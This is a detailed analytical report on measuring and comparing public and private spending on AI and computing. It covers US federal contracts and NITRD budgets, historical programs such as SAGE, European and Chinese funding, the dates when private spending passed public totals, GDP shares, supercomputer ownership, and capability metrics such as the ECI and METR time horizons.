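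Denford and colleagues compare these contracts with two earlier batches and report that obligations rose by 966 percent from the second batch to the third. The batches cover very different lengths of time, however, so an analyst should first divide each by its length in years:

| Contracts starting | Length (years) | Obligated ($bn) | Obligated per year ($bn) | Ceilings ($bn) | Ceilings ÷ obligations |
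|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 – January 2022 | 5.25 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| January 2022 – September 2023 | 1.7 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| September 2023 – March 2026 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 91.8 | 12.8 |

Yearly obligations rose about eightfold between the first two batches and sevenfold between the last two. The raw totals rose less than threefold and then almost elevenfold, but most of that acceleration comes from the unequal lengths of the periods. The yearly rates are approximate because each contract's money is counted in the batch in which the contract began, though the government may add obligations for years afterward.

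The last column shows why ceilings are a poor measure of spending. In the first batch, the ceilings were 1.4 times the obligations, so using them would overstate spending by only 40%. In the third batch, they were almost 13 times the obligations. Many of the newer contracts price each order separately, which lets an agency keep the option of placing large orders without committing to them.

Some details in the Brookings count are also inconsistent. It lists 657 defense contracts for the second batch but only 489 contracts across all agencies. It also attributes 98 percent of AI spending to two industry codes, but the obligations it gives for new contracts under those codes total $383 million, not $7 billion. Many contracts had no code yet, which may explain part of the gap. The overall totals may still be sound, but an analyst would need the underlying contracts to break them down by industry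 or agency.

### Why the American figures disagree

For 2024, the AI Index gives $5.9 billion and the research budget about $4 billion, while the Brookings contracts average $2.9 billion a year over a period that includes 2024. The Brookings figure is the lowest because it leaves out grants, but it is still higher than the AI Index's $0.81 billion for contracts and OTAs in 2024. Part of this gap may reflect growth in 2025 and early 2026, which the AI Index doesn't yet cover.

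The search method probably matters too. A search for "AI" misses a contract whose description mentions only machine learning, and it counts all of a large software contract that mentions AI once. The AI Index avoids some of the overcounting by ignoring obligations from before AI appears in an award, but it seems to count all later ones, even if AI is a small part of the work.

NSF's figures suggest that this has a large effect. By the AI Index's shares, NSF gave about $1.9 billion in AI grants in 2024. NSF itself reported $825 million of AI research for fiscal 2024, and its entire budget for computing research was only $2.0 billion. The difference in years can't explain a gap that large. More likely, many NSF projects use AI as one tool among several, and the AI Index counts the whole grant while NSF counts only the AI portion.

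None of the three counts captures much classified spending. Federal Budget IQ notes that NITRD's figures exclude classified programs, and public contract records omit classified contracts. Defense spending on AI is therefore higher than any of these sources show, by an unknown amount. Adding a guess to the series would hide this gap, so it is better to label the total "unclassified".

The AI Index is the best source for the main narrow series because it covers twelve years of obligations using one method. Taking the research budget as a lower estimate puts unclassified federal spending on AI in 2024 at about $4 billion to $6 billion. Extending the AI Index series with NITRD's figures for 2025 and 2026 would be misleading, because the change of source alone would look like a fall of more than a quarter.

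### Government computing before 1991

The broad series is harder to build for the early decades, because the US government had no single computing budget. According to the National Research Council, federal investment in computing had reached $15 million to $20 million a year by 1950. For most of the next 25 years, the record consists mainly of the costs of separate programs:

| Program | Period | Cost in dollars of the time |
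|---|---|---|
| Whirlwind, the first real-time general-purpose digital computer | 1944 to early 1950s | $17.4 million |
| SAGE, a computerized air-defense system | Completed 1963 | $8–12 billion |
| ARPA's computing office | 1965 | $15 million in one year |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, a DARPA program aimed at machine intelligence | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion |
| Frontier, the first American exascale supercomputer | Contract signed 2019 | More than $600 million |

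An exascale machine can carry out at least a billion billion calculations a second. Frontier's cost overlaps with the Department of Energy's later research budgets, and spending on the Strategic Computing Initiative overlaps with other counts of DARPA's research spending. Adding the table's figures to the yearly series would therefore count some spending twice.

Final costs are a better basis for the spending series than planned costs, as the Whirlwind computer shows. Its designer first proposed a two-year project for $875,000. The Office of Naval Research eventually spent about $3.6 million on it and the Air Force spent $13.8 million, which together came to about 20 times the original plan.

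SAGE is harder to count because much of its cost had little to do with computers. The Air Force built 23 centers that combined information from radars on land, at sea and in the air. IBM supplied 56 computers for the system and earned a little over $500 million, about 4 to 6 percent of SAGE's estimated cost. Consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since the early 1960s, so the full program would cost around $80 billion to $120 billion today. If all of that went into a computing series, this one air-defense system would be about as large as decades of later research budgets. It is more sensible to include IBM's $500 million as computer purchases, add Whirlwind as research, and report the full cost of SAGE in a note.

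Consistent yearly data on federal computer science research begin in 1976. The National Research Council reports that this funding grew from $180 million in 1976 to $960 million in 1995, both in 1995 dollars. If it grew at a steady rate, the growth factor g was (960 ÷ 180)^(1/19), or about 1.092 a year. The total for the 15 years from 1976 to 1990 would then be

$180 million × (g^15 − 1) ÷ (g − 1) ≈ $5.4 billion

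in 1995 dollars. This is only a rough estimate, since funding actually stagnated in the early 1980s and grew faster later. It also excludes electrical engineering, where some of the research on chips took place. Federal research funding for that field was between about $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion in most years, but it included work on electric power that has nothing to do with computing.

An analyst also has to decide whether to include development, the work of turning research into products. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that the computer industry spent about seven times as much on development as on research in the early 1980s. The choice can reverse a trend. In the office and computing equipment industry, federal money for research and development together fell from about $504 million in 1976 to $257 million in 1979, while federal money for research alone rose from about $126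 million to $167 million. These amounts are the industry's totals multiplied by the federal shares that the National Research Council lists.

### The computing research budget since 1991

From fiscal 1991, NITRD's yearly budgets give the broad series a firmer basis. They cover networks, software, cybersecurity, chips, supercomputers and, more recently, AI. NITRD has no budget of its own, and its total is the sum of what member agencies spend from their budgets, as Figliola (2009) explains in *The Federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program*. Membership grew from 13 agencies in 2009 to 25 by 2022, so some of the growth in the total could come from new members or wider reporting.

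The yearly amounts in *History of NITRD Funding* (2012) rise from $489 million in fiscal 1991 to $3.74 billion in fiscal 2012 and add up to $44.3 billion. For later years, the annual reports and summaries of them provide these values:

| Fiscal year | NITRD total ($bn) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.49 | Estimate |
| 2017 | 4.54 | Request |
| 2019 | About 5.7 | Estimate |
| 2022 | About 7.8 | Estimate |
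| 2023 | 9.6 | Request |
| 2024 | 11.2 | Actual |
| 2025 | 11.6 | Estimate |
| 2026 | 7.8 | Request |

The values for 2016 and 2017 come from the Congressional Research Service. The 2019 value comes from Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019), which gives the 2020 request as $5.5 billion, $195 million less than the year before.

The series is missing six years between 2012 and 2025. Linear interpolation gives a total of about $86 billion for fiscal 2013–2025, including about $31 billion for the missing years. Adding the $44.3 billion for 1991–2012 brings the total to roughly $130 billion, not adjusted for inflation. Analysts who need more than a rough total can get the missing years from NITRD's online dashboard.

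Even a complete set of yearly values would not be fully comparable across years. The dashboard uses estimates for fiscal 2000–2009 and actual amounts for most later years. For fiscal 2009, Figliola lists a request of $3.55 billion, while the figure published in 2012 is 9 percent higher, at $3.88 billion. NITRD has also redefined its research categories many times and added one for AI only in fiscal 2020. According to GovWin IQ's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement*, the total for 2023 was $1.8 billion above the previous year's request mainly because the Pentagon had started reporting its AI research.

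Supplemental funds, which Congress provides outside the regular budget, can distort single years. NITRD first put them at $1.53 billion for fiscal 2023, then revised that figure to $244 million a year later. The change came almost entirely from one telecommunications agency, whose amount fell from $1.35 billion to $3.4 million. The same agency, which funds research on communications networks, accounts for $389 million of the $413 million increase in NITRD's total between fiscal 2024 and 2025, so spending on computing research outside that agency hardly grew.

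In 1995, the last year of the older series, federal funding for computer science research was $960 million and NITRD's budget was $1.04 billion. These amounts are close enough to show both series on one chart, with a visible break between them. But the series cover different work, and one overlapping year isn't enough to calculate a reliable conversion factor, so the cumulative total should start in 1991, with the estimate for 1976–1990 listed separately. No comparable yearly total exists for 1945–1975, and adding up the famous programs wouldn't produce one.

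The broad series also leaves out most government spending on ordinary computers, such as those that process taxes and benefits. Those purchases belong in a separate procurement series. They matter for studying the government as a customer, especially in the 1950s, when the promise of sales to nuclear weapons laboratories encouraged IBM to build new machines.

### Europe and China

European figures measure something different from the American ones, though they look comparable. Stanford HAI finds about $3.7 billion of AI contracts in European countries from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The annual amount rose from about $0.7 billion in 2023 to $1.25 billion in 2024.

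These figures are amounts awarded, and many are upper limits. Some come from framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum budget for later purchases. Others come from dynamic purchasing systems, which are open lists of approved suppliers. European records often don't show how much a government later bought, or when. They also lack systematic data on grants, which make up most of the American total.

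Europe's $3.7 billion is therefore more comparable to the $3.9 billion of American contracts than to the $20.4 billion, which would wrongly suggest that the United States spent more than five times as much as Europe. The American contract figure contains obligations, however, so European governments may have committed less than the similar totals suggest. Europe's research grants would need a separate series, built from the budgets of the European Union and its member countries.

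Public supercomputers are another large part of European spending. The number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia grew from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, partly through EuroHPC, a joint European supercomputing program. China had 85 and North America 41. These counts include machines that governments share with companies. They don't measure spending, since one large machine can cost as much as many small ones.

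The European Union is also planning AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centers that governments and companies would fund jointly. Like the private announcements, these plans belong in a separate table until someone signs a contract. The public series should then include only the public contribution. For example, if public bodies paid a third of the cost of a €4 billion center, about €1.3 billion would go into the public series and €2.7 billion into the private one.

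In China, much of the public money for AI companies comes through government guidance funds. National and local governments set up these funds to buy shares in companies in favored industries, often together with private investors. The funds invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $7.7 billion a year.

This number needs an explanation if it appears beside the American $20.4 billion. A guidance fund receives shares that it may later sell at a profit or a loss, whereas a research grant gives the government nothing to sell. Companies can also spend a guidance fund's money on work unrelated to AI. If a guidance fund and a private fund invest in the same deal, a database may record the whole deal as private investment, so anyone adding the two sources for China would have to remove the shared deals. The guidance funds should have their own line,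 based on the money they invested rather than the sizes announced when governments created them.

### Subsidies, tax relief, shares and shared machines

Chip subsidies can enter a public spending series by accident. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provides US government money for chip factories and research. Instrument Business Outlook's *Federal R&D Obligations for the NIH Decline in FY24* reports that, because of this law, research and development obligations at the National Institute of Standards and Technology rose sixfold to $7.5 billion in fiscal 2024. NITRD's tables list a budget of $224 million for the institute that year. Switching from NITRD's figure to the obligations figure would make the institute's contribution look about 33 times larger.

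Chip factories also make chips for phones, cars and weapons, so their subsidies don't belong in the narrow AI series. The subsidies fit best on a separate line for industrial support, next to the broad series. A study of the whole chip supply chain could include them, but it would have to subtract them from chipmakers' capex before adding public and private spending together, because the companies' accounts may already include the full cost of the factories.

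Tax relief also needs a separate line, because the government gives up revenue instead of paying anyone. Its effect on the private series depends on its form. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers in a state that waives a 6 percent sales tax. The state gives up $600 million, and the company's capex is $10 billion because it never paid the tax. If the company instead gets a $600 million tax credit after the purchase, its cash capex is still $10 billion, although its net cost is $9.4 billion. Adding the credit to capex would count $600 million twice. In both cases, the estimate of lost revenue assumes that the company would have bought the servers there without the tax break, which may not be true.

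When a government buys shares, it spends public money, but the purchase isn't a cost in the same sense as a grant. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from awards that Intel had already won but not yet received, including $5.7 billion under the CHIPS Act, so a series that included both the awards and the share purchase would count the $8.9 billion twice. It is best to move the amount from the subsidy line to a line for equity stakes and to record any later sale separately. A rise in the share price changes the value of the stake but not what the government spent.

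The analyst should assign spending on shared machines to whoever paid for them, because ownership and use can both mislead. A company may own a computer that a public laboratory partly paid for, and a government may describe a data center as national infrastructure even if private firms financed all of it. Stanford HAI gives examples of OpenAI or Nvidia working with national governments or local telecommunications companies to build computing capacity. If each side's share isn't clear from the contract, the analyst should leave the project out of both series and list its total cost in a note.

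Governments also rent computers from private cloud companies. All of this rent is public spending, but a combined public and private total shouldn't also include the part of the provider's capex that the rent covers. The same applies to the rent that AI companies pay.

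## Comparing the two on one basis

The AI Index reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 alongside $20.4 billion of federal AI spending from 2013 to 2024. Stanford HAI labels both periods, but the resulting ratio of 14 compares one year of private investment with twelve years of federal spending. Over matching periods, private investment was 19 times federal spending in 2024 and 23 times from 2013 to 2024. In 2025 the ratio was probably about 40.

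### Matching the periods

Stanford HAI puts private investment for 2013–2025 at $757.3 billion. Subtracting the $285.9 billion invested in 2025 leaves $471.4 billion for 2013–2024. Private investment rose by 160.2 percent in 2025, so the 2024 total was $285.9 billion ÷ 2.602, or $109.9 billion.

| Comparison for the United States | Private ($bn) | Public ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private 2025, public 2013–2024 | 285.9 | 20.4 | 14 |
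| Both 2013–2024 | 471.4 | 20.4 | 23 |
| Both 2024 | 109.9 | 5.85 | 19 |
| Both 2024, federal AI research budget only | 109.9 | 3.98 | 28 |
| Both 2024, federal contracts and OTAs only | 109.9 | 0.81 | 136 |
| Both 2025, public figure projected | 285.9 | 7.0 | 41 |

The mismatched pair makes the gap look smaller than it is, because the public figure covers eleven more years. It also hides a change in the ratio's direction. The ratio of private to federal spending fell from about 25 for 2013–2023 to 19 in 2024, so federal spending was catching up in relative terms before private investment jumped in 2025. The AI Index has no federal figure for 2025 yet, so the last row assumes that federal spending grew by 20 percent, as it did in 2024. To hold the ratio at 19, it would have had to reach about $15 billion.

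The choice of public spending series matters as much as the choice of years. CSIS compares $3.3 billion of non-defense federal AI research in fiscal 2025 with $109 billion of private investment in 2024, a ratio of 33. That comparison mixes two years and excludes defense research. The ratio of 136 is worse because it excludes grants, which make up most federal AI funding.

Even the matched ratios compare different kinds of money. A company that sells shares to a private investor can spend the money on salespeople or save it for later years, whereas a federal grant usually pays for a particular research project. The ratios therefore show who funds American AI organizations, but they are a poor measure of how much research each side does.

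The American ratio doesn't hold in other countries. Private AI investment in China was $131.8 billion for 2013–2025, less than the estimated $184 billion that government guidance funds put into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Private investment averaged about $10 billion a year and public investment about $8 billion. The two series may share some deals, but the ratio is much closer to 1 than to 19. In Europe, private investment was about 16 times public AI contracts in 2024. The comparable American figure is the 136 in the table, but European contract values are often ceilings, which lowers Europe's ratio.

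### One year of capex against 35 years of public research

Federal funding for computing research since fiscal 1991 totals roughly $130 billion before adjusting for inflation. For comparison with recent capex, converting each year's amount with the Consumer Price Index gives a total of about $175 billion in 2025 dollars. Consumer prices rose about 2.4-fold between 1991 and 2025, so the $489 million for fiscal 1991 becomes about $1.2 billion, while the amounts for the last few years hardly change.

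Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $416 billion on capex in 2025, 2.4 times the 35-year federal total. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is also more than the federal total, even after adding another year of research spending and inflation.

The federal total is uncertain because it relies on interpolation for six years, but no plausible correction would reverse the result. If the government had spent as much in every year since 1991 as it did in 2025, its highest year even after adjusting for inflation, the total would be 35 × $11.6 billion, or $406 billion, slightly less than the four companies spent in 2025. The same rate since 1945 would give about $940 billion, more than the companies expect to spend in 2026, but that would be a large overestimate because real federal spending on computing research in the early 1990s was a tenth to a fifth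 of today's.

Fitzgerald puts the four companies' total capex over their whole history at more than $2 trillion, about 15 times the federal total of $130 billion. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation, and much of the $2 trillion went on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing.

Capex and research budgets buy different things. The part of the federal budget that most resembles capex is the NITRD category for large computing systems and the software that runs on them, which the National Science and Technology Council puts at $1.89 billion for fiscal 2025. The four companies' capex was about 220 times that amount, or about 150 times if two-thirds of it was for AI. The private lead is therefore far larger in computing equipment than in AI funding generally.

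### When private spending passed the public total

A crossing date is the year in which one year of private spending first exceeds all public spending up to then. It compares a flow with a total on purpose, and it is a milestone rather than a measure of relative size. Private spending F passes the public total in the first year t for which

F(t) > Σ G(s) × P(t) ÷ P(s)

where G(s) is public spending in year s, P is the price level, and the sum runs over all years up to t. Leaving out the price terms makes the public total too small and the crossing too early.

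The table applies this test to federal computing research since 1991. The capex figures cover the five hyperscalers. Those for 2023 and 2024 are extrapolated backward using Epoch AI's trend of 72 percent growth a year. The AI column includes only capex above the early-2023 rate of roughly $140 billion a year.

| Year | All capex ($bn) | AI part of capex ($bn) | US private AI investment ($bn) | Federal total, nominal ($bn) | Federal total in that year's prices ($bn) |
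|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 65 | No estimate | Not used | 77 | 93 |
| 2023 | About 150 | About 10 | Not used | 107 | 144 |
| 2024 | About 260 | About 120 | 110 | 119 | 159 |
| 2025 | Nearly 500 | Over 300 | 286 | 130 | 175 |

Total capex passed the federal total sometime between 2020 and 2023, but most capex in those years had little to do with AI. The AI part of capex passed the federal total in 2025. In nominal dollars the two were already about level in 2024, so skipping the inflation adjustment could move the date a year earlier. Private AI investment also passed the federal total in 2025, with or without the inflation adjustment.

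Other definitions move the crossing date much further. The AI Index's narrow federal series begins in 2013 with only $80 million, when corporate investment in AI worldwide was already $14.6 billion. Private investment is therefore ahead from the start, and the crossing date mostly reflects where the data begin. Federal agencies had by then paid for AI research for decades, including the $1 billion Strategic Computing Initiative.

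Private spending passes federal AI spending later if we count only what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute. They spent about $23 billion in 2025, slightly less than the total of all federal AI awards since 2013, assuming those awards kept growing. In 2026 they are on course to spend more than twice that total. Their spending is still far below the broad total for computing research.

A broader measure of public spending can also delay the crossing. Including the 1976–1990 estimate adds about $11 billion in today's money, and counting the whole SAGE air-defense system adds $80 billion to $120 billion. The public total for 2025 is then around $290 billion, almost the same as that year's private AI investment, so the crossing could come in 2025 or 2026.

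For most purposes, 2025 is the best answer. It comes from comparing AI spending with a long record of public spending in constant prices, and two different measures of private spending give the same year. But the date doesn't show which side contributed more to AI. Servers wear out or become obsolete within several years, whereas researchers can use a published result for decades without buying it again.

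### Spending as a share of the economy

Inflation adjustment doesn't account for the growth of the economy, so analysts often divide spending by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts hyperscaler capex at 0.3 percent of US GDP in 2019 and 1.4 percent in 2025. For historical projects, a common source is a table by the venture investor Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*

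| Spending | Year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified federal AI spending | 2024 | 0.02% |
| Apollo program | 1966 | 0.7% |
| AI-related investment inside the United States | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| Telecom networks | 2000 | 1.2% |
| Hyperscaler capex, worldwide | 2025 | 1.4% |
| Interstate highways | 1964 | 2.0% |
| Railroads | 1870 | 6.0% |
| Housing | 2005 | 6.6% |

The 0.8 percent figure comes from Juniewicz (2026), *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases as a share of GDP and counts purchases above that trend as AI spending. It then adds data center construction and an estimate for networking equipment. Spending on all computing infrastructure was about 1.5 percent of GDP by this measure, twice its earlier average, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page gives 1.4 percent for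 the same quarter.

The figure of 0.8 percent is consistent with Slok's 1.4 percent for the year before, once Slok's figure is limited to AI spending in the United States. Roughly 70 percent of hyperscalers' capex is in the United States, and perhaps 70 percent of their 2025 capex was for AI. Multiplying 1.4 percent by both shares gives about 0.7 percent. Neither the 0.8 percent nor Slok's figure measures what AI adds to GDP, because many of the chips are imports.

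On the narrower measure, AI investment in early 2026 was about as large a share of the economy as Apollo was at its peak. It has probably exceeded that peak since then. The four companies' capex rose by more than half between the first and third quarters, and if American AI investment grew at the same rate, it reached about 1.2 percent of GDP. That would match the telecom boom but remain well below housing or the railroads.

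Claims that AI spending is far larger than every earlier project usually rest on broader definitions of AI spending. The Washington Times (2026) describes $800 billion of capex by five companies as AI investment worth 2.5 percent of GDP, but that figure includes their foreign data centers and their other business. Goldman Sachs warns about both problems in *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) and adds that hyperscaler capex omits privately held companies and firms in Asia. The economics newsletter Apricitas counts all American investment in data centers, computers and software, about 3.5 percent of GDP, and finds that the boom is far larger than the interstate highways, whereas the highways are larger under Juniewicz's definition.

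Some of the historical spending figures have problems too. Tunguz lists the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at $36 billion in today's money, or 0.9 percent of GDP in 1945. But $36 billion is about what the whole project cost, according to TechRadar. Dividing a project's total cost by one year's GDP repeats the error in the ratio of 14. If the cost were spread over three years, the share would average about 0.3 percent a year.

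TechRadar also reports a Reuters figure of nearly $1.6 trillion invested in AI since 2013, compared with $250 billion to $300 billion for Apollo. The AI figure is close to the $1.62 trillion total of the AI Index's figures for corporate investment from 2013 to 2024. If it came from there, it covers the whole world and includes mergers and acquisitions. The Apollo figure is what the US government spent on rockets, spacecraft and staff.

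The first row of the table may matter most for public policy. Apollo's peak share of GDP was about 35 times that of federal AI spending in 2024. SAGE, a single computerized defense system, took about 0.2 percent of GDP a year when its cost is averaged over ten years, which is ten times the share that all unclassified federal AI work takes now.

### Who owns the machines

Ownership of AI computers offers a check that doesn't require sorting dollars into categories. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had to have AI chips and, when it began operating, at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance. The paper classifies a system as public if a government or university owned it, and as mixed if it had owners from both sectors or if a government paid more than a quarter of a private project's cost.

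Between 2019 and 2025, companies' share of total performance roughly doubled to 80 percent, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. Public computing still grew quickly, with the performance of leading public systems increasing 1.9-fold a year, but leading private systems grew 2.7-fold a year. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about eight, or (2.7 ÷ 1.9)^6. A count of machines would not show the fall in the public share, because the number of state-backed AI supercomputers in North America rose nearly sevenfold between 2018 and 2025.

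The gap between private and public computing can differ depending on whether it is measured in dollars or computing power. In March 2025 the leading private system was xAI's Colossus, with hardware worth an estimated $7 billion. The leading public one was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which cost $600 million. Colossus cost about 12 times as much but was about 4.5 times as powerful. Part of the difference may come from discounts that public buyers receive, and the estimate for Colossus could be very inaccurate.

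The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and Pilz and colleagues expect it to cover government machines better because governments publish more about them. The true public share is therefore probably below the 15 percent in the dataset. In the extreme case where the dataset contained every public machine but only 15 percent of all capacity, the public share would be 15 percent of 15 percent, or about 2 percent. The true share could be anywhere between 2 and 15 percent, but uneven coverage can't easily explain such a large shift toward companies.

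Newer data from Epoch AI avoid much of the coverage problem by starting from chip sales instead of known machines. In these data, the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The 71 percent covers only those five companies, so it doesn't imply that the private share has fallen from 80 percent. Smaller cloud providers, xAI and most Chinese buyers are also private, or at least aren't government agencies.

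The sales data can't give an exact public share because Epoch AI has no category for governments and puts the US national laboratories under "Other", along with many companies. "China" in the data means buyers based in China, whether or not the state owns them. "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support, made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of that equipment. Governments therefore own some of the 29 percent that the hyperscalers don't, but probably only a small part of it.

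Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them rather than the customer that uses them, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to own little of the compute they run on. Likewise, a university that rents time on Amazon's computers adds nothing to the public share.

### Complement or displacement

Some people see the gap as a sensible division of labor. The National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". Dienes, a former Apple engineer who founded a defense technology company, told Nextgov that industry works quickly on things it hopes people will pay for, while government can act purely for the benefit of society. On this view, the two sides have no reason to spend similar amounts, because public money should go to work that companies neglect, and that work may cost far less than data centers.

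Some historical examples support this argument. Figliola cites a National Research Council finding that email and instant messaging were unplanned by-products of government-funded research in the 1960s on sharing expensive computers among many users. An article in Fortune (2025) traces parallel computing, on which Nvidia and the cloud companies depend, partly to federal programs of the 1980s. But these are success stories that supporters of public funding chose, so they can't show the average return on federal research.

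Figliola also reports an older objection that a large federal program could pick winners and draw industry toward the government's research priorities. That seems less of a danger now that private investment is at least 19 times federal AI spending. Agencies and universities are more likely to follow the companies, for instance by choosing research topics that suit the companies' models and tools.

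If private and public research complement each other, a private boom is no reason to cut public research and might make it more valuable. The president's request for fiscal 2026 would cut the National Science Foundation's computing research budget by 57 percent, from $1.96 billion to $836 million, and increase DARPA's by 8 percent, though Congress may decide otherwise. The foundation pays for much of the open-ended university research that the complement argument relies on, so the request fits poorly with the council's own description of federal AI work.

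Other researchers worry that companies are displacing universities and leaving governments less able to oversee AI. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023. Academics can rent chips, but renting more than a few thousand can be too expensive even for short periods, so they work with smaller models. Governments also know less about the machines and research that exist, because companies disclose less than public laboratories do. Lawmakers increasingly hear from the industry itself, which supplied 37 percent of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2025, compared with 15 percent from universities.

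Federal AI spending grew almost every year from 2013 to 2024, so the spending record doesn't show displacement in the strict sense of private money driving out public money. Universities and agencies lost share because companies grew faster, and a smaller share of a much larger field can still mean more research. The loss of share matters more for work that requires a system near the frontier, since the cost of such a system has risen faster than public budgets.

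Training a frontier model costs far more than checking one. A single machine like Colossus would take about 60 percent of a year's federal budget for computing research, so the government could hardly match companies without a program on the scale of SAGE or Apollo. For oversight, Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report the performance of their largest systems and the total size of their infrastructure, which would cost the government little. Independent testing also requires access to the models, which money alone wouldn't secure.

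## Setting spending beside measured capability

The length of software task that AI models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, while hyperscaler capex has grown by about 70 percent a year. Each 1 percent rise in capex has therefore accompanied a rise of about 4.3 percent in task length. For AI companies' spending on compute, which has grown about 3.5-fold a year, the corresponding rise is 1.8 percent. Because these apparent elasticities only describe how spending and task length rose together, they don't show how much capability another dollar would buy.

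### What one ECI point means

A single benchmark works badly over several years, because models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining Epoch AI's results from nearly 40 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards also use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index built the same way. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

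P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and models one, two and three units better score 73, 88 and 95 percent. Equal steps in ability add 23, 15 and then 7 percentage points, so a raw benchmark score seems to slow down even when progress is steady.

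Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The scale has no natural zero, so percentage changes are meaningless and analysts have to work in points. Globaia, which charts the index, notes that each refit can move older scores by a few points. Analysts should therefore take the whole series from a single download.

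In data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Individual scores are less certain than the trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 159 to 166. The width of that interval equals about half a year of progress at the recent rate.

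### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, builds its time horizons from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

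P(T) = 1 ÷ (1 + (T ÷ H)^k)

Here T is the time a task takes a human, and H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the chance of success is 80 percent when T is a fifth of H, which makes k about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then have an 80 percent chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 23 percent chance of completing a four-hour one.

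A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with a one-hour horizon may not be able to do every hour-long task in a professional's job, because METR's human testers resemble new hires with no knowledge of the project, and its tasks have clear goals that a computer can check.

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it is natural to measure their growth in doublings, but some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases as the time a task takes humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's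 was about an hour in early 2025, so much of the growth in between was in this easier range.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, about 3.6 months, which is equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or about tenfold growth, a year.

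### Choosing a measure

The ECI is better for comparing many companies and kinds of model, because Epoch AI scores far more models than METR does. For example, in May 2026 METR still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5. Time horizons are easier to explain and can be used to calculate an elasticity, but they cover a narrower range of work.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same change in temperature. If that is right, an analyst can say with confidence that one model is better than another, but any claim about how much better it is, or how fast models are improving, depends partly on the scale used.

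Results from real work also differ greatly from results on test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. Models are also weak at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An elasticity from METR's main series therefore applies to well-defined software tasks and probably overstates progress elsewhere.

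### The same comparison with two spending series

If capability and spending both grow at steady rates, the apparent elasticity is

elasticity = ln(yearly growth factor of the horizon) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of spending)

For capex this is ln 10 ÷ ln 1.7 = 2.30 ÷ 0.53, or about 4.3. For compute spending it is ln 10 ÷ ln 3.5 = 2.30 ÷ 1.25, or about 1.8. The factor of 3.5 is halfway between OpenAI's threefold growth and Anthropic's fourfold growth.

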